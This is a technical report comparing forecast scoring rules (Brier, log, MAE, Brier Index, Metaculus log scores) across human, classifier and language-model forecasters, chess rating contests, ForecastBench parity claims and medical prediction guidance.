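In theory, the mixture should encourage exaggeration. Suppose six of eight attempts are correct and the mixture has equal parts. The target is then 0.875 for each correct answer and 0.375 for each wrong one. A model that cannot tell them apart minimizes its absolute error by giving a confidence of 0.875, although its chance of being right is 0.75. Ma and colleagues prove that separate training gives honest confidence under a strictly proper score, but absolute error is not strictly proper.

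The ECE does not show whether the models exaggerated. A model that assigned each answer a confidence of either 0% or 100%, and assigned the wrong one to 14% of them, would have an ECE of 0.14, about the same as the model trained on single outcomes. Oddly, the Brier-trained model's confidence levels clustered near the extremes in this experiment, although its reward gives no incentive to exaggerate.

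*REHEARSE* (2025) compares a log rule with a linear one in a calibration game for language models, using two models, two datasets and five runs of each combination. The log rule had only a marginal advantage. The linear rule is not strictly proper, although the paper says both rules are. It adds c − 1/k for a correct answer and subtracts it for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence and k is a constant. If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected score is (2p − 1)(c − 1/k), which is linear in c, so the best report is again 0 or 1. Because the two rules have different incentives, the similar results suggest that the models were not maximizing their scores in the game.

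### Effort, unknown probabilities and rank

Danz's students only had to repeat a number, so false reports were easy to detect, but the experiment didn't test whether a score encourages people to research a difficult question. With language models, the true chance that an answer is right is unknown, and training changes the answers as well as the stated confidence. The models of Damani, Tan and Ma have at most about 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may learn to exploit faulty incentives more easily. None of these experiments used RMSE or a grouped deviance as the reward.

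All of these experiments also rewarded forecasters for their own scores rather than their rank. In many contests only rank counts, and then even a proper score can reward exaggeration. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and every rival says 70%. A forecaster who says 71% has a 70% chance of finishing alone in first place under both the Brier and log scores, while one who says 70% can only tie. Saying 71% makes the expected score slightly worse, but a contest with a single prize does not penalize that. Experiments that reward forecasters by rank could test whether people exaggerate in this way.

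## Past forecasts scored again

Researchers can test how much the choice of measure matters by scoring old forecasts in several ways and counting the changes in rank. Some of these studies find almost perfect agreement between the Brier and log scores, and others find almost none. Much of the difference comes from how often the forecasters gave a probability of 0 or 1 and were wrong.

### Ten forecasters and 21 questions

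Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, used forecasts of world events from a website open to the public. More than 1,000 people had forecast over 200 questions, but they had picked the questions themselves, so few had many in common. Merkle and Steyvers found ten people who had all answered the same 21 yes-or-no questions, and ranked them by the Brier score, the log score and a score from the beta family (α = 9, β = 3) that gives most weight to high thresholds:

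| Forecaster | Brier | Log | Beta | MAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 |

A rank correlation is 1 if two orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The correlation between the Brier and log scores' orders was only 0.15. Forecaster 1 fell from third place to last, and four others moved by four places. The beta score's order was closer to the Brier score's (0.81) than to the log score's (0.31), but the forecaster it ranked first was only sixth by the Brier score.

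The MAE ranks above were calculated for this report from artificial forecasts, which Merkle and Steyvers published because they could not share the originals. The artificial forecasts have similar properties to the originals and produce exactly the same orders under the Brier and log scores, so they are a good guide to the original results. MAE has a rank correlation of 0.88 with the Brier score and −0.18 with the log score.

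In the artificial data, forecaster 1 gave 16 of the 21 events a probability of 0, and two of those 16 happened. Merkle and Steyvers recoded 0 as 0.0001, so each of these two mistakes added 9.2 to the total log score. Together they make up 82% of that total, but only 58% of the total squared error.

Forecasters 6 and 7 have almost the same Brier score, 0.195 and 0.199. Forecaster 7 gave probabilities between 0.18 and 0.64 on every question. Forecaster 6 usually gave probabilities close to 0 and was usually right, but gave 1 and 0.97 to two events that did not happen and 0.01 to one that did. The log score ranks Forecaster 7 second and Forecaster 6 ninth. MAE favours Forecaster 6, with 0.26 against 0.43 for Forecaster 7. Only three of the 21 events happened, so someone who said 0 every time would have had an even lower MAE of 0.14.

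### How far the cap decides the result

Without a cap, five of the ten forecasters would have an infinite log score. Rescoring the artificial forecasts with different caps gives:

| Cap | Rank correlation of log with Brier | Rank correlation of log with MAE | Forecaster 1's rank by log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00001 | −0.03 | −0.33 | 10 |
| 0.0001 (used in the paper) | 0.15 | −0.18 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 6 |
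| 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 5 |

The disagreement between the two scores in these data therefore depends heavily on Merkle and Steyvers's choice of cap. With a cap of 0.01, the scores mostly agree. No cap is obviously right, which is partly why *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), a study of forecasters on the website Good Judgment Open, uses the Brier score. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are fairly common there, and according to the paper, it is difficult to justify one way of adjusting them over another.

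Ten people are also too few to estimate the correlation reliably. If they were a random sample of forecasters, a rough 95% interval around 0.15 would run from about −0.5 to 0.7.

### Individuals against the crowd

Merkle and Steyvers also compared each of 624 people who had answered at least eight questions with the average forecast on the questions that person had chosen. By the Brier score, the average beat 519 of them (83%), which is the usual "wisdom of crowds" result. It hardly changed under any beta score with α equal to β, a group that includes the log score, even though the Brier and log scores had ranked the ten forecasters very differently.

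Under a less familiar score, with α = 0.4 and β = 3.45, the average forecast beat only 333 people, or 53%. That score gives most weight to low thresholds, which suits someone who acts when the chance of an event passes roughly 10%. The questions were worded so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. The average was good at predicting that nothing would change, but some of its predictions were poor when something did. Individuals predicted change more often, so they avoided more of the large penalties.

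Merkle and Steyvers do not recommend that score. They deliberately looked for strictly proper scores that would make the effect disappear, and found some. More usefully, they found that rankings changed little among scores with the same ratio α/(α + β), as long as it was between about 0.2 and 0.8. How heavily a score penalized false alarms relative to misses mattered more than its exact shape.

### Earlier studies that found agreement

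Earlier researchers generally thought that the choice of proper score made little difference. Staël von Holstein wrote in 1970 that different scoring rules gave "essentially the same rankings" when based on average scores, and in 1971 Winkler reported similar rankings across rules for forecasts of American football.

Bickel reanalyzed Staël von Holstein's data. In one experiment, 72 people forecast stock prices in five categories over ten sessions. The rank correlation between the quadratic score (an equivalent of the Brier score) and the log score was between 0.77 and 0.94 in single sessions and 0.86 for the average scores. In another experiment, 30 people forecast the weather, and the correlation was 0.88. Yet switching from the log to the quadratic score would have moved one of those 30 people up 11 places and another down nine. A correlation summarizes the whole group, so it can be high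 even if the choice of score greatly changes a few people's ranks.

Bickel compared the quadratic and log scores on five years of exams from a decision analysis course at Stanford, taken by 1,030 students. Each exam had 15 multiple-choice questions, and students gave a probability to each of four answers. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.991 for total exam results and ranged from 0.906 to 0.999 for single questions. On one question, a tenth of the students would have dropped in rank by at least 21% of the class if the quadratic score had been used instead of the log score.

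Such drops on a single question are possible only when the question has more than two answers. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) gives an example from football. One forecaster gives a team's win, draw and loss probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and another gives 55%, 45% and 0%. If the team wins, the second forecaster has the better log score because they gave the win a higher probability. But the first has the better Brier score, 0.19 against 0.20, because they spread the remaining probability more evenly.

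The Stanford exams show much more agreement between the scores than the world-event questions do, even though questions with four answers give the scores more room to differ. This is probably because the students were graded by the log score. A student who gave 0 to the right answer could lose more than the rest of the exam was worth, so students had a strong reason to avoid 0s. In the weather experiment, where the correlation was lower, participants received feedback based on the quadratic score. The studies differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive, but it suggests that how often forecasters say 0 depends on how they expect to be scored.

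### Classifiers in the 2000s

*An experimental comparison of performance measures for classification* (Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Modroiu, 2009) compares MAE, squared error and log loss on forecasts from machine learning classifiers, programs that assign cases to classes and give a probability for each class. The forecasts came from six kinds of model, including decision trees, logistic regression and a small neural network, trained on 30 datasets. All six are far simpler than current systems, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but few other studies compare these measures on such a broad set of forecasts.

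The datasets had between 80 and 5,000 cases, and half of them had more than two classes. For each dataset, Ferri and colleagues scored the six models on 100 test sets and calculated the rank correlations over the 600 results. The averages over all datasets were:

| Pair of measures | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| MAE and squared error | 0.73 |
| Squared error and log loss | 0.63 |
| MAE and log loss | 0.11 |

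Squared error comes between log loss and MAE, as it does for the ten human forecasters. It agreed even more closely with plain accuracy (0.88) than with either of them. Knowing which model had the lower MAE would have been almost no help in telling which had the lower log loss.

*Data Mining in Metric Space* (Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2004) found that squared error and log loss were closely related. Ferri and colleagues give two possible reasons why their own results differ. The studies may have handled forecasts of 0 differently, and the earlier one used only two-class problems.

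The cap is the more convincing explanation. Ferri and colleagues set it at 0.00001, so a wrong forecast of 0 scores 11.5 in natural logarithms. Their smallest dataset has test sets of 16 cases, where one such mistake adds 0.72 to the average. That alone is worse than the 0.69 scored by giving 50% to every case in a two-class problem. Decision trees can easily make this mistake, because a branch with no training cases of some class may give that class a probability of 0. Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil used relatively large datasets, where such branches are less of a problem.

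The evidence is mixed on how the number of classes affects the agreement between squared error and log loss. More classes can make the two scores disagree, as in MacKay's football match. When Ferri and colleagues split their datasets by number of classes, they found most correlations slightly stronger with several classes than with two, yet they concluded that correlations are worse for multi-class problems. The paper doesn't report separate two-class and multi-class figures for squared error and log loss, so it's unclear which finding applies to them.

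Calibration may also have played a part. Skalak, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana studied how to choose a classifier when the final performance measure is not yet known, and found that an important factor is whether the classifier has been calibrated. Calibrating a model usually removes many of its unjustified forecasts of 0 or 1, which produce the errors on which log loss differs most from the other measures.

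### Which measure finds the better model

A low correlation shows that two measures differ, but not which one to trust. To find out, Ferri and colleagues built pairs of artificial models in which one was better by design, then added noise until the measures began to rank the worse model higher.

Each model gave probabilities to 100 cases. Cases with a probability above 0.5 belonged to the positive class and the others to the negative class. The researchers then replaced 10 of the better model's probabilities and 20 of the worse model's with random numbers, which left the models about 95% and 90% accurate. They repeated this 10,000 times at each level of noise. Picking the better model at random would be wrong half the time.

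When the noise was in the outcomes, the measures differed little. Averaged over all noise levels, choosing by accuracy gave the worse model 29% of the time, by squared error or MAE about 31%, and by log loss 33%. When the noise was in the probabilities, choosing by squared error gave the worse model only about 9% of the time, compared with 13% for MAE and 18% for accuracy. Log loss did reasonably well with a little noise but was the worst measure with a lot, because the noise pushed many probabilities to 0 or 1. In another test, the researchers removed most of the positive cases. Squared error and log loss were still fairly reliable for identifying the better model, but MAE was less so.

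These results favour squared error, but the artificial models represent forecasters poorly. Apart from the replaced numbers, every case with a probability of 0.6 belonged to the positive class, so the models were badly underconfident from the start. The experiment shows which measures are robust to noise when the classes are almost certain, but it provides little evidence about events that are uncertain even to someone who knows the true probabilities.

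### Language-model forecasters

According to *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), most earlier work on forecasting with language models focuses on a single measure. Studies that report several are therefore still rare, but a few from 2026 allow a comparison.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained copies of the open model GPT-OSS-120B with five different proper scores as the reward. They then tested all five, and the original model, on 965 questions about news events, with five forecasts per question. All forecasts were capped at 0.001:

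| Reward used in training | Brier score | Log score | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.057 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.043 |
| Beta, α = 2, β = 8 | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.045 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.054 |
| Beta, α = 8, β = 8 | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.095 |
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.110 |

The Brier and log scores rank the models in the same order except for the top two, each of which ranks first on the score it was trained with. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.94. Ranking by binned calibration error (ECE) changes the order more and puts the Brier-trained model fourth.

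The swap between the top two models is weak evidence of a real difference, because their Brier scores differ by only 0.0005. If their squared errors on a typical question differed by just 0.05, the standard error of that gap would be about 0.0016, three times the gap. The main comparison also uses only one training run per reward.

The model trained with α = β = 8 ranks fifth by both the Brier score and the log score, but the size of its improvement differs greatly between them. It achieved 61% of the best model's improvement over the original by the Brier score, but only 11% by the log score. Its reward gave most weight to thresholds near 0.5, so training did little to discourage confident mistakes. Someone deciding whether that training was worthwhile could reach opposite conclusions from the two scores.

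In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models about the future of simulated worlds. To remove the luck of single outcomes, they then ran each world 1,000 times from the same starting point and estimated the true probabilities. For 3,000 yes-or-no questions about a simulated city, they measured the forecasts' squared distance from these probabilities, which corresponds to the Brier score, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which corresponds to the log score. The rank correlation with a general index of the models' capabilities was 0.82 for squared distance and 0.80 for divergence.

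So more capable models forecast better by either measure. The two measures may still have ranked the models differently, since those two figures are compatible with a rank correlation between the measures as low as 0.31. But there is reason to expect agreement on the rare events, because every model overestimated their probabilities on average, with mean forecasts from 0.05 to 0.30 when the true probabilities averaged 0.015. If two forecasts of an event are both too high, the lower one has the better expected score under every strictly proper score. Such scores can disagree in expectation about a single event only when one forecast is too high and the other too low.

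In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) compared four language models' forecasts with market prices for events that had not yet happened. Models that better remembered similar past events were closer to the market by both squared distance (p = 0.008) and absolute distance (p = 0.003), though this doesn't show that their forecasts were more accurate. Absolute distance doesn't reward exaggeration here because the target is a price, not a single outcome.

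### Extreme forecasts, short records and rare events

Confident mistakes explain the largest changes in rank. With a cap of 0.0001, being certain and wrong on one of 21 questions adds 0.44 to a forecaster's average log score and 0.05 to the Brier score. The increase in log score is more than the gap between first and sixth place among Merkle and Steyvers's ten forecasters.

A single wrong forecast made with certainty affects the average score less in a longer record, but errors that recur at a steady rate affect it just as much. If 1% of someone's forecasts are certain and wrong, they add 0.092 to the average log score and 0.010 to the average Brier score. So short records make the measures' rankings less stable, but length alone can't make the rankings agree. Recent studies of language models limit the problem with a milder cap. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which tests 12 model configurations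 on 230 events, uses 0.001 for the log score, as do Turtel and colleagues.

Many of the remaining changes in rank occur because forecasters are nearly tied, and these matter less. A small change in the weights can swap two such forecasters, but so can a new set of questions. Their swapping is therefore poor evidence that two measures reward different skills. If four of the log-trained model's 4,825 forecasts were certain and wrong, its log score would rise by about 0.0057, enough to move it out of first place.

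Rare events can separate the measures even if nobody makes a confident mistake. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) considers 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts all the rare-event questions perfectly but says 50% to the others has an average Brier score of 0.125. Now suppose a rival says 5% to every rare-event question but can sort the others into events with a 75% chance and events with a 25% chance:

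| Forecaster | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect on rare events, 50% on the others | 0.125 | 0.347 |
| 5% on rare events, 75% or 25% on the others | 0.118 | 0.380 |

The rival does better on the Brier score but worse on the log score. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, so the rankings differ because the two scores reward different skills. Neither a longer record nor a cap of 0.001 would remove this difference.

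The mix of questions can matter as much as the measure. In a strategy game that Lee and colleagues also used, nine of the 24 models beat the base rate on rare events. These nine gave the lowest forecasts overall, which worsened their scores on questions with probabilities between 5% and 95%. On a benchmark with mostly rare events, the same low forecasts would have improved their overall scores.

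## Measures chosen by contests, benchmarks and clinical guidance

Researchers can rescore old forecasts with as many measures as they like, but a contest organiser has to pick one before the results are in, and the entrants then design their forecasts to score well on it.

### Two chess contests

In 2010 the chess statistician Jeff Sonas and the website Kaggle ran a contest to see whether anyone could predict chess results better than Elo ratings, the standard rating system. *How I won the "Chess Ratings — Elo vs the Rest of the World" Competition* (Sismanis, 2010) describes the rules. Entrants received about 65,000 past games and had to forecast about 8,000 later ones. A win for White counted as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, so entrants were forecasting White's expected score rather than the probability of a win.

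The organisers added up each player's errors for each month, whichever colour the player had, and took the RMSE of these totals rather than of the errors in individual games. If a player's forecasts for four games add up to 2.2 points and the player scores 3, the error is 0.8. The winning score was about 0.69. Forecasting 0.5 for every game would give an RMSE of at most 0.5 if games were scored individually, but the winning score could be higher because errors within a month add up.

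Adding a player's errors over the month before squaring gives more weight to mistakes that repeat. If a player's rating is slightly too high and adds 0.05 to each of nine forecasts, the monthly error is 0.45 and its square is 0.2025. Squaring each of the nine errors first and then adding them gives only 0.0225. Chance contributes equally to both figures on average, because independent errors tend to cancel when added. The monthly rule is therefore good for detecting wrong ratings, especially those of players with many games.

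Because the rule scores monthly totals, it doesn't penalize some other mistakes. Suppose X, Y and Z each play one another once in a month, and a forecaster raises X's expected score against Y, Y's against Z and Z's against X by 0.2 each. Each player's expected score rises by 0.2 in one game and falls by 0.2 in the other, so the totals don't change. The squared version of the rule is therefore strictly proper for monthly totals but not for single games. This hardly mattered in practice, since a system with one rating per player can't raise all three forecasts at once.

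Sismanis won without training his program on the contest's measure, the monthly RMSE. The program minimized the squared errors of single games, with more weight on recent ones, plus a penalty for ratings far from the average rating of a player's opponents. The penalty kept a few results from moving a rating too far. The fourth-place entrant, however, tuned his system to the monthly RMSE.

The size of the test probably affected the standings more than the choice between these two kinds of squared error. During the contest, the public leaderboard used only a fifth of the test games, and the final ranking used the rest. Sismanis made his winning entry within four weeks, then abandoned its approach because the leaderboard scores did not match the results of his own tests. In *Kaggle Chess Ratings Competition* (2010), an entrant named Colin reports slipping to about 23rd on the public leaderboard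 but finishing tenth, with 0.70018 against the winner's 0.69477. *Running Kaggle Chess Ratings Contest* (Sonas, 2010) calls the lack of data the contest's biggest flaw. Sonas would also have spent more time choosing the measure, although he was still not convinced that a better one existed.

Another entrant, interstice (2010), complained that RMSE rewards conservative forecasts close to White's average score, and thought that absolute error would encourage bolder ones. Absolute error does so only in lopsided games. Suppose two players are evenly matched, and White wins 35% of the time, draws 40% and loses 25%. White's expected score is 0.55, but the median result is a draw, so absolute error, applied game by game, favours an even more cautious forecast of 0.5. Rewarding conservative forecasts is also reasonable when the forecaster knows little about the players.

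Sonas changed the rule for a larger contest in 2011, which Sonas (2011), in *The Deloitte/FIDE Chess Rating Challenge*, describes. It had about two million past games, 88,000 games to predict and 189 teams. He now scored each game separately, with a measure called binomial deviance. A forum thread about ratings for the game of Go, *2020 Rating and rank tweaks and analysis*, quotes the formula, which the statistician Mark Glickman had suggested. It is the mean over all games of

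−[Y log₁₀ E + (1 − Y) log₁₀(1 − E)]

where Y is White's result and E the forecast. Sonas thought that scoring by game, by month or by tournament would all work well. He preferred single games because entrants could then tune their systems with standard methods such as cross-validation. His account does not present the change as a way to punish overconfidence, though the logarithm does that too.

Despite its name, the measure is a log score in base 10. Getting a deviance requires subtracting the saturated model's score and multiplying the result by 2 ln 10, or about 4.6. The saturated model forecasts 0.5 for every draw and scores 0.301 on each, so even perfect forecasts would not score zero. The saturated model's score is the same for everyone and doesn't affect the ranking.

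The quoted formula includes no cap on forecasts, although people sometimes remember the contest as having one. Without a cap, a forecast of 0 or 1 would get an infinite score for a draw or the opposite result. Limiting forecasts to between 0.01 and 0.99 would keep the score for a single game to at most 2, which is eight times a typical average.

After the contest, Sonas used a further 112,837 games to compare the Elo system with the average forecast of the two best teams. Elo scored 0.257 and the average forecast 0.248. He considers the winners' systems about 15% more accurate. The average forecast's score is only 3.5% lower than Elo's, but its improvement over always forecasting 0.5, which scores 0.301, is 20% larger than Elo's. The size of the improvement depends heavily on the baseline, even when the measure is the same.

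Sonas also tried absolute error on players' final scores in tournaments. In one event with six players, with forecasts rounded to half points, the Elo forecasts were off by a total of 7 points and the winners' forecasts by 6. The winners' forecasts also had the better log score, 0.293 against 0.296. Sonas says that one small tournament proves nothing, but over 221 tournaments the winners' forecasts of the final scores were usually better. Absolute error is much less of a problem here than for single yes-or-no events, because a total over ten games has a median close to its mean.

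The two contests had different data and entrants, so comparing their standings can't isolate the effect of the new measure. Sismanis won the first contest and came sixth in the second. Tim Salimans won the second, drawing on the methods of the top two entrants in the first. The Elo rating system came 80th.

The main problem in the second contest was that some entrants improved their forecasts by using the schedule of the games they were predicting. In many tournaments, players who are doing well meet stronger opponents, so an unusually strong set of opponents suggested good results. Neither measure could have stopped entrants from doing this, because a proper score rewards any information that improves a forecast, including information that would not be available in real life. Sonas prevented this in a follow-up round, and Salimans's system was again one of the two best.

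### ForecastBench and the Brier Index

The benchmark ForecastBench compares AI forecasters with superforecasters, people whom earlier tournaments had identified as exceptionally accurate. On 4 March 2026 its leaderboard switched from the Brier score to the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

This is one minus RMSE. Kučinskas and colleagues wanted to avoid squared units, which few readers can interpret, and to give better forecasters a higher number. (The root sacrifices strict propriety, but with hundreds of independent questions the incentive to exaggerate is negligible.)

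| | Brier score | Brier Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 0.086 | 70.6% |
| Best AI systems, early 2026 | 0.103 | 67.9% |
| Always forecasting 50% | 0.25 | 50% |

The index is easier to read, but it's easy to mistake for the share of questions that a forecaster got right. Someone who gave 51% to every event that happened and 49% to every event that didn't would be on the right side of 50% every time but have an index of only 51%.

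Taking the root did not change the order of the forecasters, but it changed the forecast of when AI would catch up. The benchmark's researchers fit a straight line to the best AI systems' scores over time and extend it to the superforecasters' level. The projected date was March 2027 with the Brier score and May 2027 with the index. The root stretches differences more when scores are better. An improvement of 0.017 in the Brier score is worth 2.3 points of the index when it starts from 0.150 and 2.8 points when it starts from 0.103. Steady progress in the Brier score therefore looks like accelerating progress in the index, which a straight line misses.

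The 95% intervals around both dates spanned about two years, so the two-month shift was unimportant. In July 2026, before either date, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind.

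For each system, the institute tested the hypothesis that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. High p-values don't prove equality, since a short record also produces them. But Cassi AI's system had also become the first to overtake the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets. On the benchmark's other questions, which it generates from data such as share prices, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters in preliminary results.

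### Objections to the parity claim

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but some of its objections are reasonable. The human forecasts date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated them. Good Judgment says they normally work in teams and revise often. It also argues that many of the questions are unlike those its clients ask.

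Its remaining objection is that a system could rank highly on ForecastBench by repeating market prices. Forecasters see the market price for each market question, and an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how well a copier would do. On market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts are due from the forecaster's own squared error. Let D be the average difference and C the average squared error of the market price over all the market questions. The published index is then

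(1 − √(D + C)) × 100%

On 11 August 2026, C was 0.0769, which gives:

| Forecaster | D | Brier Index, market questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cassi AI | −0.0220 | 76.6% |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | 75.6% |
| Market price on the due date | 0 | 72.3% |
| Market price shown to forecasters, ten days older | 0.0076 | 70.9% |

Copying market prices therefore can't by itself explain Cassi AI's result, and the superforecasters saw the prices too. But most entries did no better than copying would have. After correction for the number of tests, 442 of the 527 entries with enough questions to test were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better. Dominus describes this as losing to the price they were shown, which is slightly unfair to the entries because the test uses the more accurate price from the due date.

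Without the correction, Cassi AI (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) both beat the market. Dominus considers the uncorrected tests fair because other people had singled out these two beforehand. This is convincing for the superforecasters, whom the benchmark included from the start, but less so for Cassi AI's system, which drew attention for topping the same leaderboard. Their D values differ by 0.0047, which is small compared with the 95% interval around either one, more than 0.03 wide.

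The index can also change when the difference D does not. Between April and August, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3% to 75.6%, although their forecasts were two years old and their D had not changed. Newer questions had turned out harder for the market, which raised C by 37%. Their lead over the due-date price shrank from 4.0 to 3.3 points for the same reason. Anyone who compares indexes from different months could mistake this for a decline in skill. The remedy is to quote D, or to publish the copier's score beside the others, as Dominus recommends.

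Good Judgment's point about the old human forecasts still stands, and the institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Other evidence from 2026 also puts AI near the top. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, considers language models close to the best humans, though a year earlier he had written that they could not compete. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialized systems.

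### Metaculus and small gaps

The forecasting website Metaculus chose logarithms. All its scores are types of log score, according to LessWrong's page on scoring rules. The simplest compares two forecasters. On a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is

100 × ln(first forecaster's probability for what happened / second forecaster's probability for it)

If a bot says 80% and a professional says 85%, the bot scores −6.1 against the professional if the event happens and +28.8 if it does not. The peer score makes the same comparison between a forecaster and each of the others who answered the question, then averages the results, so the peer scores on a question add up to zero. Both scores remove much of the effect of a question's difficulty, because a surprising outcome hurts all the forecasters being compared.

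The average score translates into a likelihood ratio. An average of −1.25 over 99 questions adds up to −124, so the second forecaster made the outcomes e^1.24, or about 3.4, times as probable as the first did. (For numerical questions, the score uses probability densities.)

Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. It picks the bots by their results on other questions, so that luck on the shared questions can't decide who is on the team. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, gives the bot team's average head-to-head scores:

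| Season | Bot team's score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Good Judgment wrote in July that the professionals had led all of these contests by a large margin, but this is not true of the 2026 results.

The usual test of whether a gap is real divides the average score by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the scores on single questions divided by the square root of the number of questions. In spring, the 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which implies a standard error of about 1.8 and a standard deviation of about 18. The gap of 1.25 was only 0.7 standard errors from zero. In summer, the two-sided p-value was 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2, so these data are compatible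 with a lead of about six points for either side.

The improvement from −1.25 to −0.26 is not statistically significant either (p = 0.784). If scores vary as much as they did in spring, Metaculus would need nearly 20,000 questions to reduce the standard error to 0.13, half the size of the −0.26 score. The large improvement since 2025 is several times the standard errors involved, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

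Counting the questions each side won would have made the spring result look decisive. The professionals had the better score on 64% of the questions, which would happen less than 1% of the time if each side were equally likely to win each question. But the bots often won by larger margins. Counting wins is a poor measure because it rewards slight exaggeration, as a contest with a single prize does.

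The professionals look slightly stronger in the individual rankings than in the team comparison. In summer they took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. Larger teams of bots did worse than the team of ten, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

Extreme forecasts are risky under the log score. In Metaculus's survey of bot makers in autumn 2025, keeping forecasts between a minimum and a maximum was the practice most strongly correlated with success among the winning bots (0.48), though this doesn't show that it caused the success. A bot that says 99.9% instead of 97% gains 2.9 points when it is right and loses 340 when it is wrong, so the bolder forecast improves its average score only if it is right more than 99.1% of the time. Unlike a cap applied by the scorer, a bot's own limits lower its score when near-certainty is justified.

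### Guidance for medical models

Anyone choosing a measure in medicine must also consider how doctors will use the forecasts. In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster and colleagues (2025) assess 32 measures for models that give the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. They check each measure against two requirements. It should be proper, and it should measure either purely statistical performance or the value of decisions, with the harm from mistakes properly counted. Seventeen measures meet both requirements and 14 meet one. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged patients who have the condition with the share of patients with the condition who are flagged, meets neither.

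Mean absolute error is among the measures they class as improper. So is the discrimination slope, which is the average forecast for events that happened minus the average for those that did not. Both reward exaggerated forecasts. For the 200 events in four groups, forecasting the observed proportions gives a slope of 0.37, while forecasting 0, 0, 0.5 and 1 gives 0.51.

They also reject measures that first sort patients into "yes" and "no", such as accuracy, at most thresholds doctors use. Suppose doctors operate when the chance of cancer is above 10%, and a patient's true chance is 20%. The correct forecast leads to a "yes", which is accurate only 20% of the time. A forecast of 5% leads to a "no", which is accurate 80% of the time, although the patient should have had the operation. Accuracy is proper only at a threshold of 50%. A version that gives equal weight to patients with and without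 the condition is proper only when the threshold equals the base rate.

Van Calster and colleagues consider four things essential to report: the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the forecasts for patients with and without the condition. The Brier score and the log score are not on the list, although both are proper. A single number that combines calibration with the ability to tell the two groups of patients apart would help a doctor less than seeing each separately.

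The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that did not, with ties counting as half. It is 0.85 for A, B and C because all three rank the groups in the same order. It does not reveal any of their errors, so the calibration plot is also needed.

Net benefit does depend on the errors, but only on those that change a decision. For users who act when the forecast is above a threshold t, it is

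Net benefit = (events correctly flagged / N) − (false alarms / N) × t/(1 − t)

The last factor follows from the threshold. Someone who acts at a 10% chance accepts nine false alarms for each event caught, so each false alarm counts as a ninth of an event. For the three forecasters:

| Threshold | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.371 | 0.374 | 0.374 |
| 10% | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 22% | 0.276 | 0.276 | 0.269 |
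| 82% | 0 | −0.028 | −0.028 |

At a threshold of 1%, A does worst because its forecast of 0.002 leaves the first group unflagged. At 22%, C does worst because it flags the second group, and at 82%, B and C do worse than never acting. A clinic that treats patients above 10% would make the same decisions with any of the three.
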